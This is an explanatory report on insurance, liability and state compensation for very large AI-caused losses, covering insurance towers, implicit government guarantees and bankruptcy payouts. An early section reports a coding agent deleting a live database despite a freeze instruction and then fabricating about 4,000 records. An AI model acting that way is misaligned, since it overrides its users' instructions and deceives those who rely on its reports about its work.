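# Could States Compensate the Victims of a Very Large AI-Caused Loss?

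## Who is expected to pay after a disaster

Disaster compensation is money paid to people who lost a relative, their health, their property or their income in a large accident, attack or natural catastrophe. In most legal systems, whoever wrongfully caused a harm must compensate the victims. This works fairly well for ordinary accidents, mainly because the drivers and companies that victims sue usually have insurance. By one estimate in Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), liability insurers pay 90 percent of the money victims collect this way.

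When a loss is very large, the company at fault runs out of both money and insurance, and the government has to decide whether taxpayers will cover the rest. Governments have faced that decision after nuclear accidents, terrorist attacks and bank failures. None has faced it after an AI failure of comparable size, so the evidence comes mostly from those cases and from the reasoning of economists and insurers.

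### What counts as an AI-caused loss

An AI-caused loss is harm from a distinct event in which an AI system was a main cause. The clearest example is an accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one in which a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database, despite instructions to freeze all changes, and then fabricated about 4,000 records. A similar failure in a power grid or a payment system would cost far more.

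Misuse by criminals or states also counts. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model Claude against dozens of targets, and that the model had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A fault in one model that affects everyone who uses it counts too. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80 percent of business deployments rely on just three model providers, so a single defect could hit thousands of firms on the same day. Insurers call this a correlated loss, and they fear it because their business depends on averaging many unrelated losses.

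Gradual job loss falls outside the term. It has no date and no obvious defendant, and governments deal with it through taxes and welfare.

The cause of the loss affects who ends up paying. After an accident, victims can sue the company that built or ran the system. After an attack, the criminal seldom has any money and a foreign state is usually immune from suit, so victims are left to sue the AI company. It is far from clear when a court would hold that company responsible for someone else's crime. Liability is even harder to establish when harm emerges from many AI agents interacting. Trout thinks developers would probably escape liability for much of this harm under present law, because nobody could identify the cause. In cases like these, the state could be asked to pay before any company had paid anything.

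### Three things called compensation

Suppose a 40-year-old electrician who earns $70,000 a year permanently loses the use of both hands. A court that found someone liable would award full damages, which aim to restore what the injury took. They would cover up to 25 years of wages ($1.75 million before any adjustment), medical care and a sum for pain. Full damages are the most generous form of compensation but also the slowest, because the electrician has to prove who was at fault and how much was lost.

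A compensation scheme might instead pay an amount set by a table of injuries, say $400,000. The electrician would have to prove the injury but usually not fault, and in return would often give up the right to sue. Workers' compensation, which covers injuries on the job, works roughly this way.

Emergency relief pays for shelter, food, urgent treatment and perhaps a cheque for a few thousand dollars. It is based on people's immediate needs and does not measure what they lost.

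A government could make a small or a very large payment after a disaster and say in either case that it had compensated the victims. If a disaster killed 50,000 Americans, a relief payment of $10,000 to each bereaved family would cost $500 million. US officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when they weigh costs and benefits, and paying that amount would cost about $650 billion for the deaths alone.

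### The order of payers

Insurers think of cover for a large risk as a tower, in which each layer starts paying when the one below is exhausted. At the bottom, the company itself bears the first part of the loss, called the retention. Its insurers pay next, followed in a few industries by a pool to which all the member companies contribute. The state pays after that, and the victims bear whatever is left, called the residual loss. In practice, a victim's own health or property insurer often pays early and then tries to recover the money from the company at fault.

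The company's layer ends when its assets do. Shareholders lose what they invested and nothing more.

Insurers stop earlier than most people assume, because every policy has a limit and a list of exclusions. Trout gives the example of a policy with a limit of $5 million per claim: if one data breach produces 50 lawsuits, the insurer still pays $5 million in total. Trout also considers it all but guaranteed that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which covers a good part of what people fear from AI. Even without exclusions, capital runs short. Trout and colleagues expect losses in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without breaking them, and they treat losses above roughly $50 billion as all but uninsurable. (The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, and so has an interest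 in how much of the tower private insurers fill. But here he is describing a limit on the product.)

An industry pool can pay more, up to whatever cap the law or the members' contract sets. Trout and colleagues propose one for the leading AI developers, structured as a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. But there are very few of these developers. If five companies split a $100 billion loss evenly, each would owe $20 billion, and would have to pay it just as customers and investors were losing faith in the whole industry. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a similar effect on nuclear power, hurting every operator in the country.

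Unlike an insurer, the state has no policy limit. It can tax and borrow to compensate victims, up to the amount the legislature will approve and lenders will lend.

The best-known working tower of coverage is the one for American nuclear power, created by the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Trout and colleagues give its layers as about $500 million from insurers, then about $13 billion from the industry collectively, and then the government. Private layers of that size would cover an AI loss of $10 billion. They would leave about $86 billion of a $100 billion loss uncovered, and would cover less than 2% of a loss of $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

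The government has also only vaguely defined its layer of coverage. It once formally promised to indemnify nuclear operators, but Trout recounts that it phased this out in favour of making the industry share more of the risk. For losses above the industry's share, the statute now commits Congress only to review the accident and take whatever action it judges necessary, and it specifies no sum.

### Companies that cannot pay what they owe

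Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay the damages it would owe. When a company is judgment-proof, victims are left unpaid, and the company also has less reason to be careful beforehand.

Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets runs an AI system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A safety measure that halves the chance would save the public $50 million a year in expected harm, so it is worth its cost of $30 million a year. But the company can lose no more than its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. The measure would save the company $2.5 million a year, so on financial grounds alone it should decline. If the accident happens, victims will collect at most 5% of their losses, and probably less, because lenders who hold collateral get paid first.

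Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy. If the company had to insure the full $100 billion, and the insurer could check whether the measure was in place, the measure would lower the premium by about $50 million and the company would adopt it. With only $20 billion of insurance, the measure would save about $12.5 million a year in premiums and expected losses combined, far less than it costs. In this example, the company would need roughly $60 billion at stake for the measure to cover its cost.

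Trout discusses the economist T. Randolph Beard's 1990 point that a company at risk of bankruptcy spends on safety partly with money that would otherwise go to its creditors, which makes safety slightly cheaper for the company. This discount is negligible when the odds of a bankrupting disaster are one in a thousand. There is evidence for the main effect, which is that companies spend too little on safety when they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling companies, which found that compulsory insurance improved outcomes.

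Trout tested whether a $20 billion liability would leave the leading AI companies judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. He found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could absorb it, while several start-ups plausibly could not. He concluded that other pressures, above all the race for market share, distort safety decisions more than limited assets do. He may well be right about incentives, but his test is little help in judging whether victims would be paid. He chose $20 billion as the most that private insurers could plausibly cover for one company, and a disaster could cause larger losses.

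Trout allows that two of the start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, might raise the $20 billion from investors, provided the accident did not scare them off. When he wrote, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. But a valuation is a guess about future profits, and the disaster that created the debt would undermine that guess, so victims cannot safely count on a company's market value to compensate them.

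### Why a state that promised nothing still pays

Economists call it an explicit guarantee when the law commits a state in advance to cover a loss. An implicit guarantee is the general expectation that the state will pay even without such a law. Trout and colleagues think the American government already carries an implicit guarantee for AI, and that this guarantee "cannot credibly be disavowed" before a disaster.

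By this reasoning, nobody would believe a government that announced it would never pay for an AI disaster. If believed, the announcement would encourage companies and households to buy more insurance and take more care. But once a disaster had happened, refusing to pay could no longer change those decisions, and thousands of people would have lost their homes or their income. The government would therefore pay, and everyone can work this out in advance.

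Aid after disasters gives people less reason to protect themselves against future ones, a problem economists call the Samaritan's dilemma. Households that expect aid buy too little insurance, which is known as charity hazard, a form of moral hazard (taking less care because someone else will bear the loss). A company that causes a disaster also benefits, even if it is never bailed out, because the state pays for emergency response and relief that the company would otherwise owe.

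A government that refused to pay after one flood could conceivably convince people that it would refuse again, because floods come back every few years. But for a catastrophe that may happen once in a generation, the politicians who endured the backlash would be long gone before the refusal did any good.

A better objection is that states sometimes get the company to pay. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that public charity was quite limited, although the companies relied on the government's emergency services and funds at first. BP, the main company responsible, was rich enough to survive the bill. So the implicit guarantee matters most when the company at fault cannot pay the damages it owes, which is likely after a very large AI loss.

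Trout and colleagues argue that it would be better to make the guarantee explicit, because a government that commits in advance can ask for something in return, such as premiums or security requirements. The record of explicit guarantees is mixed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers pulled back from terrorism risk, and the United States created a federal backstop, a commitment to pay losses above what private payers can bear. Trout credits that programme with bringing private insurers back, but he notes that it charges essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. He also cites evidence that it made insurers less careful than similar programmes abroad did.

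None of this gives victims a legal claim. The Samaritan's dilemma explains why a government cannot bear to leave people destitute, which is a good reason to expect emergency relief but a much weaker reason to expect full compensation. Once a family has food and shelter, its situation embarrasses the government much less, even if the government has replaced only a tenth of what the family lost.

### What Altman and Sacks were talking about

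In the podcast episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), from Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether the federal government would end up insuring AI companies as it does nuclear plants. Altman replied that when something gets big enough the government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", and that he expected it to end up in that role for AI, given the likely economic impact. He did not expect it to write the policies. Cowen said that last resort was inevitable and that he worried about the government becoming the insurer of first resort. Altman said he did not want that either.

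The episode came out on November 5, the same day that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" to help pay for the company's infrastructure. She then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, answered on November 6 that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major developers and that "if one fails, others will take its place", as ProgramBusiness reported in *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Rejects Idea Of Federal Bailout For AI* (2025). Officials told Bloomberg the next day that they were not considering a financial backstop for AI companies. Altman agreed, writing "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail" in a post that PC Gamer quoted.

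Altman's and Sacks's remarks about taxpayer support mostly concern rescuing firms rather than compensating the victims of an AI disaster. Sacks was responding to a question about financing data centres, and he was talking about a company that goes broke. His argument makes sense for that case, because customers of a failed developer can switch to a rival. It doesn't help people the developer has injured, because no rival takes over the debt. Altman's comparisons were with financial crises and badly run insurance companies, which are also mostly cases of rescuing firms. Neither promised victims compensation or ruled it out.

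Sacks's statement may be unreliable even as a promise about companies. Some weeks later he posted that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession", as Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* records. A government that believes this will find it hard to let a large developer collapse, for the same reason that it finds it hard to ignore the victims.

A single payment can also both rescue a company and compensate its victims. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan used public money to keep the plant's operator in business, partly so that it could go on paying claims. Under a strict rule against bailouts, the government would need another way to get money to the people harmed.

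## How large an AI-caused loss could be

Whether anyone can pay for an AI-caused loss depends on its size, which nobody knows in advance. This report uses four illustrative American losses, each ten times larger than the last, to compare what each payer could cover. The totals are round figures, not forecasts, and count each death at $13 million, the official value of a statistical life.

| Illustrative loss | Deaths | Deaths at $13 million each | Everything else | Nearest real event |
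|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0 | $0 | $10 billion | NotPetya, 2017 |
| $100 billion | 3,000 | $39 billion | $61 billion | September 11 attacks, 2001 |
| $1 trillion | 50,000 | $650 billion | $350 billion | None |
| $10 trillion | 500,000 | $6.5 trillion | $3.5 trillion | Covid-19 |

The largest of them equals about a third of what the US economy produces in a year.

### Losses in the billions

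Losses near the top of the table have already happened, though AI did not cause most of them. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The crashes grounded planes and closed businesses (Gorelick, 2024). A defect in a popular AI model could spread the same way.

According to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Parametrix, which sells insurance services, expected cyber policies to cover at most 10% to 20% of this loss because big companies retain much of their own risk and buy policies with low limits.

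Johansmeyer (2026) surveyed 24 cyber disasters since 1998 in *Rewriting History* and preferred a rival estimate of $1.7 billion. He rejected Parametrix's higher figure largely because it clashed with the industry's estimates of the insured loss. But the insured loss would also be small if most victims had little cover, so this is weak evidence against Parametrix. CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, put insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Insurers therefore covered roughly a quarter of the damage or more if Johansmeyer is right about the total, but may have covered as little as 7% if Parametrix is right.

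NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to at least 65 countries in 2017, cost more. The White House estimated $10 billion, or about $13 billion in 2025 dollars. Johansmeyer accepts that figure, though RAND researchers gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion. The insured loss had passed $3 billion by late 2018, and the drug company Merck accounted for over half of it (Evans, 2018, *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*). About 90% of the insured loss came from policies not written with cyber attacks in mind. Trout and colleagues think policies like these now cover most AI risk, and insurers have begun writing exclusions to remove it.

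AI played a direct part in the theft of $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The theft began on October 29, 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. According to Binance's account in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the hackers tricked an engineer with a fake job interview, then used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. Using the AI tool was one step in a plan that ran from June to October, so it is debatable whether AI was a main cause.

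The final loss is also smaller than the headline figure of $6.3 billion, which includes about $2.85 billion of assets that Binance froze, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Puts Breach Impact at $6.3 Billion, Including Frozen Assets* (2026). That leaves around $3.5 billion. Binance said it was repaying every customer from a reserve fund of roughly $1 billion and from company money, so full repayment would depend on the company's wealth. The insured share is unknown and probably small. Standard crime policies mostly do not cover cryptocurrency, and cyber policies generally exclude stolen funds, according to The Korea Times' *Binance's $6.3 bil. hack* (2026). Binance did not immediately answer Reuters' question about its insurance.

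### Direct damage and lost output

Direct damage is the value of what an event destroys, and lost output is the value of what people would have produced and sold if the event had not happened. Lost output can easily exceed direct damage.

Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $14 billion for lives and $42 billion for property. Most of the other $94 billion was lost because frightened customers stayed away. Insurers added to the losses by pulling back from terrorism cover. Bank loans required that cover, so airlines had to ground planes and developers had to stop building. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if insurers and customers reacted the same way.

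Compensation schemes mostly pay for direct damage, such as deaths, injuries, the lost wages of the injured and sometimes destroyed property. The fund that Congress set up after September 11 paid the injured and the families of the dead, but not hotels in other cities that lost business because tourists stayed home. Similarly, American courts rarely let a business that has suffered no physical damage sue a careless stranger for lost profits.

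If the part of the $100 billion loss not due to deaths split between property and output as it did after September 11, about $19 billion would be property damage and $42 billion lost output. A scheme that paid full value for lives and property would then owe $58 billion. Such a scheme could cover a far smaller share of the loss from an outage. Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate consisted entirely of lost revenue and extra expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, so a scheme limited to injury and property would have paid almost nothing.

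The same distinction affects which events count as catastrophes under state AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. An outage that cost businesses $5 billion in sales might not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages, but amendments later brought it closer to California's law. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set the dollar threshold at $500 million. Each of these dollar thresholds is at most a tenth of the smallest illustrative loss. The thresholds apply to safety plans and incident reports, and neither statute sets up a fund for victims.

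### Three prices for a death

The official $13 million figure comes from how people behave towards small risks and was not designed as compensation for bereaved families. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

At that value, 500,000 deaths come to $6.5 trillion. The first September 11 fund paid bereaved families roughly $2 million per death on average, and at that rate the same deaths would cost $1 trillion. A flat relief payment of $10,000 per death would cost $5 billion. The bill for the same deaths can therefore vary by a factor of 1,300, even before counting property damage and lost output.

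Estimates of the losses from past disasters also depend on how lives are valued. The $14 billion that Trout and colleagues give for lives lost on September 11 is under $5 million a person, so it must measure something narrower than the official value, perhaps lost earnings. Valuing each life at $13 million would raise the total cost of the attacks from $150 billion to about $175 billion.

Covid-19 killed more than 1.1 million Americans. At the official value of a life, those deaths cost over $14 trillion, not counting illness or closed businesses. Most of the dead were old, and some economists would use a lower value for people with fewer years left, but the loss exceeds $10 trillion even if the value is cut by a quarter. At the September 11 fund's rate, it would be about $2.2 trillion. The government spent trillions during the pandemic, but mostly to keep households and businesses going,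 and it never tried to pay families anything close to the value of the lives lost.

### Disasters that have not happened

No single event has cost the United States about $1 trillion in the way the third illustrative loss would, so estimates at that level come from models. The best known is from the insurance market Lloyd's, which worked with Cambridge researchers to model a cyber attack that disables a major payment system. They estimated that the attack would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, an average of three levels of severity weighted by their probability. The United States would bear $1.1 trillion of this, as Finextra reported. The mildest version, which Lloyd's treats as a one-in-30-year event, would cost the world over $2 trillion, and the worst, a one-in-1,000-year event, would cost $16 trillion. If the American share stayed the same, the worst case would cost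 the country about $5 trillion.

These figures measure lost output, so a death adds only the value of the work that person would have done. Lloyd's used the same method for a human pandemic and estimated worldwide losses of $13.6 trillion on average and $41.7 trillion at worst. Counting each death at the official value of a life would make those totals much higher. Pandemics are relevant to AI because some experts fear that future models could help people design pathogens.

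Insurance would cover little of these losses. In an earlier exercise on a global malware attack, Lloyd's and the broker Aon estimated that insurers would pay $10 billion to $27 billion, far less than the economic damage (Insurance Journal, *Global Malware Attack Could Cost Insurers $27 Billion*, 2019). They assumed policy limits between $500,000 and $200 million.

Johansmeyer (2026) is skeptical of such extreme predictions because they extrapolate so far from so little data, and he has a decent case. His *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* puts the combined cost of every cyber catastrophe since 1998 at about $350 billion after inflation. Natural disasters cost $635.8 billion in 2024 alone. The two worst events in his data, the SoBig and MyDoom malware of 2003 and 2004, cost about $73 billion each in today's money. Many of the underlying estimates are poor, and he calls his own treatment of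 one early virus "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". But he argues, plausibly, that most of the errors are overestimates, because the security firms and publishers that supply the numbers gain from alarming people.

But the attackers are changing. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. Twenty-eight years of computer viruses written by people give good reason to doubt a trillion-dollar loss from ordinary malware, much less reason to doubt one from attacks that AI systems run at scale, and no reason to doubt one from pathogens.

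### Asking insurers to work out the cost

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies regulation, and his co-authors Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) think the US Treasury already has a model for getting better loss estimates, the annual "data call" in the federal terrorism insurance programme. Treasury officials write a detailed attack scenario, and insurers estimate the resulting losses and how much they and the government would each have to pay. An outside contractor combines the answers and removes the companies' names. Most insurers in the programme have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond.

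For 2026, officials gave insurers a scenario in which terrorists blow up a cargo plane full of fuel over data centres in Virginia while others use malware to attack a large cloud provider. The scenario included exact coordinates and assumed that cloud service would return within a week. Losses in one modelled attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion.

In August 2026 Carpenter and colleagues proposed that the government do the same for AI catastrophes. One attraction is that insurers would not need to understand AI. Officials would describe the end state, such as a failed payment system or a released pathogen, and insurers would price it much as they would if AI had played no role. The proposal would also be cheap, since the terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. Trout and colleagues make a similar recommendation.

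Carpenter and colleagues admit that AI disasters might be much larger than terrorist attacks, might be global, and might trigger one another. A scenario precise enough to price, with named buildings and a one-week outage, leaves most of that out. They reply that nobody can tell what is feasible without trying, and that insuring against terrorism looked hopeless in the autumn of 2001.

Insurers are good at working out what their own policies would pay, but this can be a small part of what victims lose. An insurer that had excluded AI from all its policies could truthfully answer the data call with zero. A government could still compare the insurers' answers with an independent estimate of the damage to see how much it would face pressure to cover. However, the data call estimates cost and not probability, so it cannot settle whether a $1 trillion disaster is a serious prospect or a remote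 one.

### When compensation stops making sense

Compensation moves money from people a disaster spared to people it hit, so it requires enough surviving taxpayers with enough money. Even the $10 trillion loss would leave enough of them, though they would be poorer. It would kill about one American in 680, and most of the total is a value placed on lives rather than lost wealth.

If a pathogen killed one American in ten, paying $2 million per death would cost about $68 trillion, more than two years of national output even before counting the damage to output. Nearly every family would have lost someone, so the government would have to tax bereaved families to compensate them. Extra cash would not help much if too few workers were left to make the things people wanted to buy. Many of the dead would leave no close relative to claim for them. A flat $10,000 per death would cost $340 billion,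 which a government that still functioned could perhaps manage, so emergency relief would remain possible for losses far too large to compensate through damages.

Some experts fear that losing control of advanced AI could end in human extinction. Nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so any charge for that risk has to come beforehand. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, one of Trout's co-authors, has proposed that courts award larger punitive damages after near misses, to make companies pay for the catastrophe they risked.

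## What the AI company and its insurers could pay

Victims can collect from a company, or from its insurer, only if the law makes that company responsible. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant that a software firm built on a large developer's model, and the assistant orders the wrong doses for 200 patients. The patients could sue all three. The developer would argue that the hospital chose to let the assistant order drugs, and the hospital would reply that it could not inspect the model. Courts have decided very few cases like this.

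### Liability that nobody has settled

The Trump administration relies on such lawsuits to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who has since left his White House post, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, as Eastland reported in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). On October 9, 2026, a new federal task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences.

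Legal experts told Eastland that current law may be too weak for this job. Few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent does damage, or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do.

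Victims would also have trouble proving that a company was careless or that its product was defective, as they normally must. Geistfeld (2026) writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many legal scholars think this will usually be infeasible for AI because its decisions are so opaque. These scholars favour strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Geistfeld thinks the standard theory is biased towards strict liability.

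Strict liability would help victims win in court, but it would not give the developer any more money. So suppose, generously, that the victims win and the developer owes them everything they lost.

### The insurance developers have

OpenAI has reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. That would pay at most 3% of the $10 billion loss and 0.3% of the $100 billion loss. In established lines such as property insurance, a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover. Businesses that use AI can buy specialist AI policies, but these pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

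Anthropic has told investors much the same about itself. In the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, it warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as Zeballos-Roig reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It added that after a catastrophe any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, might lack enough capacity, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

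Companies list even unlikely dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so a warning there is weak evidence on its own. But Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and funds to cover its own risks. As CSIS says in dismissing the idea, a captive partitions a balance sheet and brings in little outside money. It could still help victims, because money inside an insurer is set aside for claims, whereas money in the developer's bank account is available to all its creditors if the developer fails.

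Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about the market as a whole. They think policies that expressly cover AI agents could reach limits in the billions by 2030, if insurers cooperate on data and standards. They propose using catastrophe bonds alongside the industry mutual to cover the largest losses. Even a $5 billion policy would cover only half of the smallest illustrative loss.

### The insurance everyone else has

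Victims might also collect from the ordinary policies of businesses that use AI, such as the hospital's. Most of these policies still cover AI by default, but insurers are trying to exclude it. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have reportedly approved more than 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A plaintiff could lose access to the hospital's insurance under that wording merely by alleging that AI was involved.

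The organisation that writes standard policy forms for American insurers has also introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies from 2026. According to the law firm Honigman, they remove cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". These are the harms for which disaster victims would most need a defendant able to pay.

An insurer that files an exclusion may never use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. The hospital may therefore still be covered, but it could lose that cover at the next renewal.

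### The tests AI fails

Insurers judge new risks by nine criteria that the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. They include whether losses occur at random, whether customers would pay an adequate premium and whether the law permits the cover. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI and found that three stood out as problems: the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry.

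Maximum possible loss is the most that a single event could cost an insurer. Suppose an insurer sells a $10 million policy to each of 10,000 businesses. If one in a thousand claims the full limit in a typical year, the insurer pays $100 million. But if all 10,000 use the same AI model and a defect in it leads them all to claim the full limit, the insurer owes $100 billion.

The average loss is hard to estimate because AI claims vary so much. CSIS compares a refund dispute in which a faulty chatbot cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright class action. This seems the least troubling of the three problems, because the two kinds of claim have little in common beyond software and insurers could price them separately.

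Information asymmetry means that the customer knows more than the insurer about its own risk. A business knows which model it runs and whether an employee really checks the output, but an underwriter usually doesn't. As a result, the riskiest businesses are the most eager to buy insurance, and the insurer cannot tell whether they take less care once they are covered (moral hazard). CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental problem, because the others become easier to fix once an insurer can check what its customers do.

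The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries about insuring AI liability are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies cover much AI liability without naming it. They predict that insurers will gradually add policies that do name it, as they did for cyber risk, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also want courts to treat each kind of AI liability separately, so that trouble insuring defamation by a chatbot need not affect cover for physical injuries.

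This is probably right for ordinary lawsuits. Berliner's criteria describe how hard a risk is to insure today, and insurers have often learned to cover risks they first refused. But separating the categories does not limit the maximum possible loss, because one defect could cause thousands of claims within a single category.

Cyber insurance is also a less reassuring comparison for large disasters. If the $16.6 billion is a year's premiums, all of it would cover about a sixth of a $100 billion loss. That market took about 20 years to mature, and it may still have left most of the CrowdStrike losses uncovered.

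### Contracts that leave the loss with the customer

A developer can also limit in advance, by contract, what it owes. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid it in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. Suppose a retailer pays $2 million a year for an AI agent that wrecks its ordering system and costs it $80 million in sales. Under such a cap, the retailer could recover at most $2 million, or 2.5% of its loss.

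Several developers make an exception for copyright claims and promise to cover their customers, but developers make no such promise for deaths, injuries, fraud or cyberattacks. Large customers dislike these terms but often accept them because only a handful of companies sell the most capable models. CSIS partly defends the caps, arguing that a developer that cannot estimate its own risk can hardly take on everyone else's.

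A liability cap binds only the customer who agreed to it. The hospital's patients have no contract with the developer, so they could still sue it for their full damages. If they sued the hospital instead, the hospital would have to pay them in full and could then recover no more than a year's fees from the developer.

The caps would therefore matter most in the $10 billion loss, which involves no deaths and could consist largely of customers' lost business. If the affected customers had paid the developer $500 million over the past year, the developer would owe them at most that amount, even if it could afford more. Some courts refuse to enforce a cap when a company was grossly negligent, so customers might recover more, though only after a long lawsuit.

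### What victims get in a bankruptcy

When a company owes more than it can pay, American bankruptcy law determines who collects first. Lenders with collateral take the value of that collateral. The costs of the case come next, then certain wages and taxes. Other unsecured creditors share what remains in proportion to what they are owed. This group usually includes people injured by the company's product, along with its suppliers. Shareholders collect only if something is left.

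Character.AI, whose chatbots are popular with teenagers, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Several families had sued it, saying their children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the chatbots (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). In December another buyer won the auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

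The winning bid was about 3% of the $1 billion at which investors had valued the company in 2023. The bid would not cover the company's debts even if the families received nothing. Lawsuits were only part of the company's trouble. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to 404 Media reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings it reviewed about how the court would treat the families' claims.

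The leading developers are far richer. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). That might not cover a $100 billion disaster, because Anthropic had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. If it went bankrupt and stopped buying, its suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts, and they would compete with the victims for the same money.

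The suppliers could not claim the whole $800 billion, because they would have to try to sell the computing to someone else. If they resold most of it and claimed $300 billion for the rest, total claims would be $400 billion, including the $100 billion owed to victims. With $131 billion in cash to divide, each creditor would get about 33 cents on the dollar, and the victims would collect about $33 billion. This ignores secured lenders and legal fees, which would be paid first.

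The $300 billion is a guess and could easily be too low. If an AI disaster frightened customers away from the whole industry, suppliers would be left with data centres that nobody wanted to rent, and their claims would grow just when the victims needed the money.

### A share price is a poor reserve

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the first day's closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). At that price, Anthropic could pay a $100 billion debt without going bankrupt by selling investors about 6% of the company.

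However, Anthropic would have to sell the shares after the disaster. BP's share price fell by more than half in the two months after the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion. Shares in Tepco, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, fell by about 90% in three months. Even after a 90% fall, Anthropic would be worth $175 billion, and in theory it could still raise $100 billion by selling new investors roughly a third of the company. But few people would invest $100 billion while courts were still adding up the claims, because their money would go towards any further claims. In Tepco's case, the Japanese state provided the rescue capital.

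Victims can also take the shares themselves. In the best-known case, Johns-Manville, once the largest American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because it expected far more lawsuits than it could pay for. The settlement created a trust, and victims had to claim from it instead of suing the company. The trust received cash, bonds, insurance money and eventually most of the company's shares.

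The trust opened in 1988 and ran short of cash within about two years, because far more people claimed than anyone had forecast. Under rules adopted in 1995, it paid 10% of each claim's assigned value, and it has not paid a higher share since. At that rate, a claimant whose claim is valued at $350,000 would receive $35,000.

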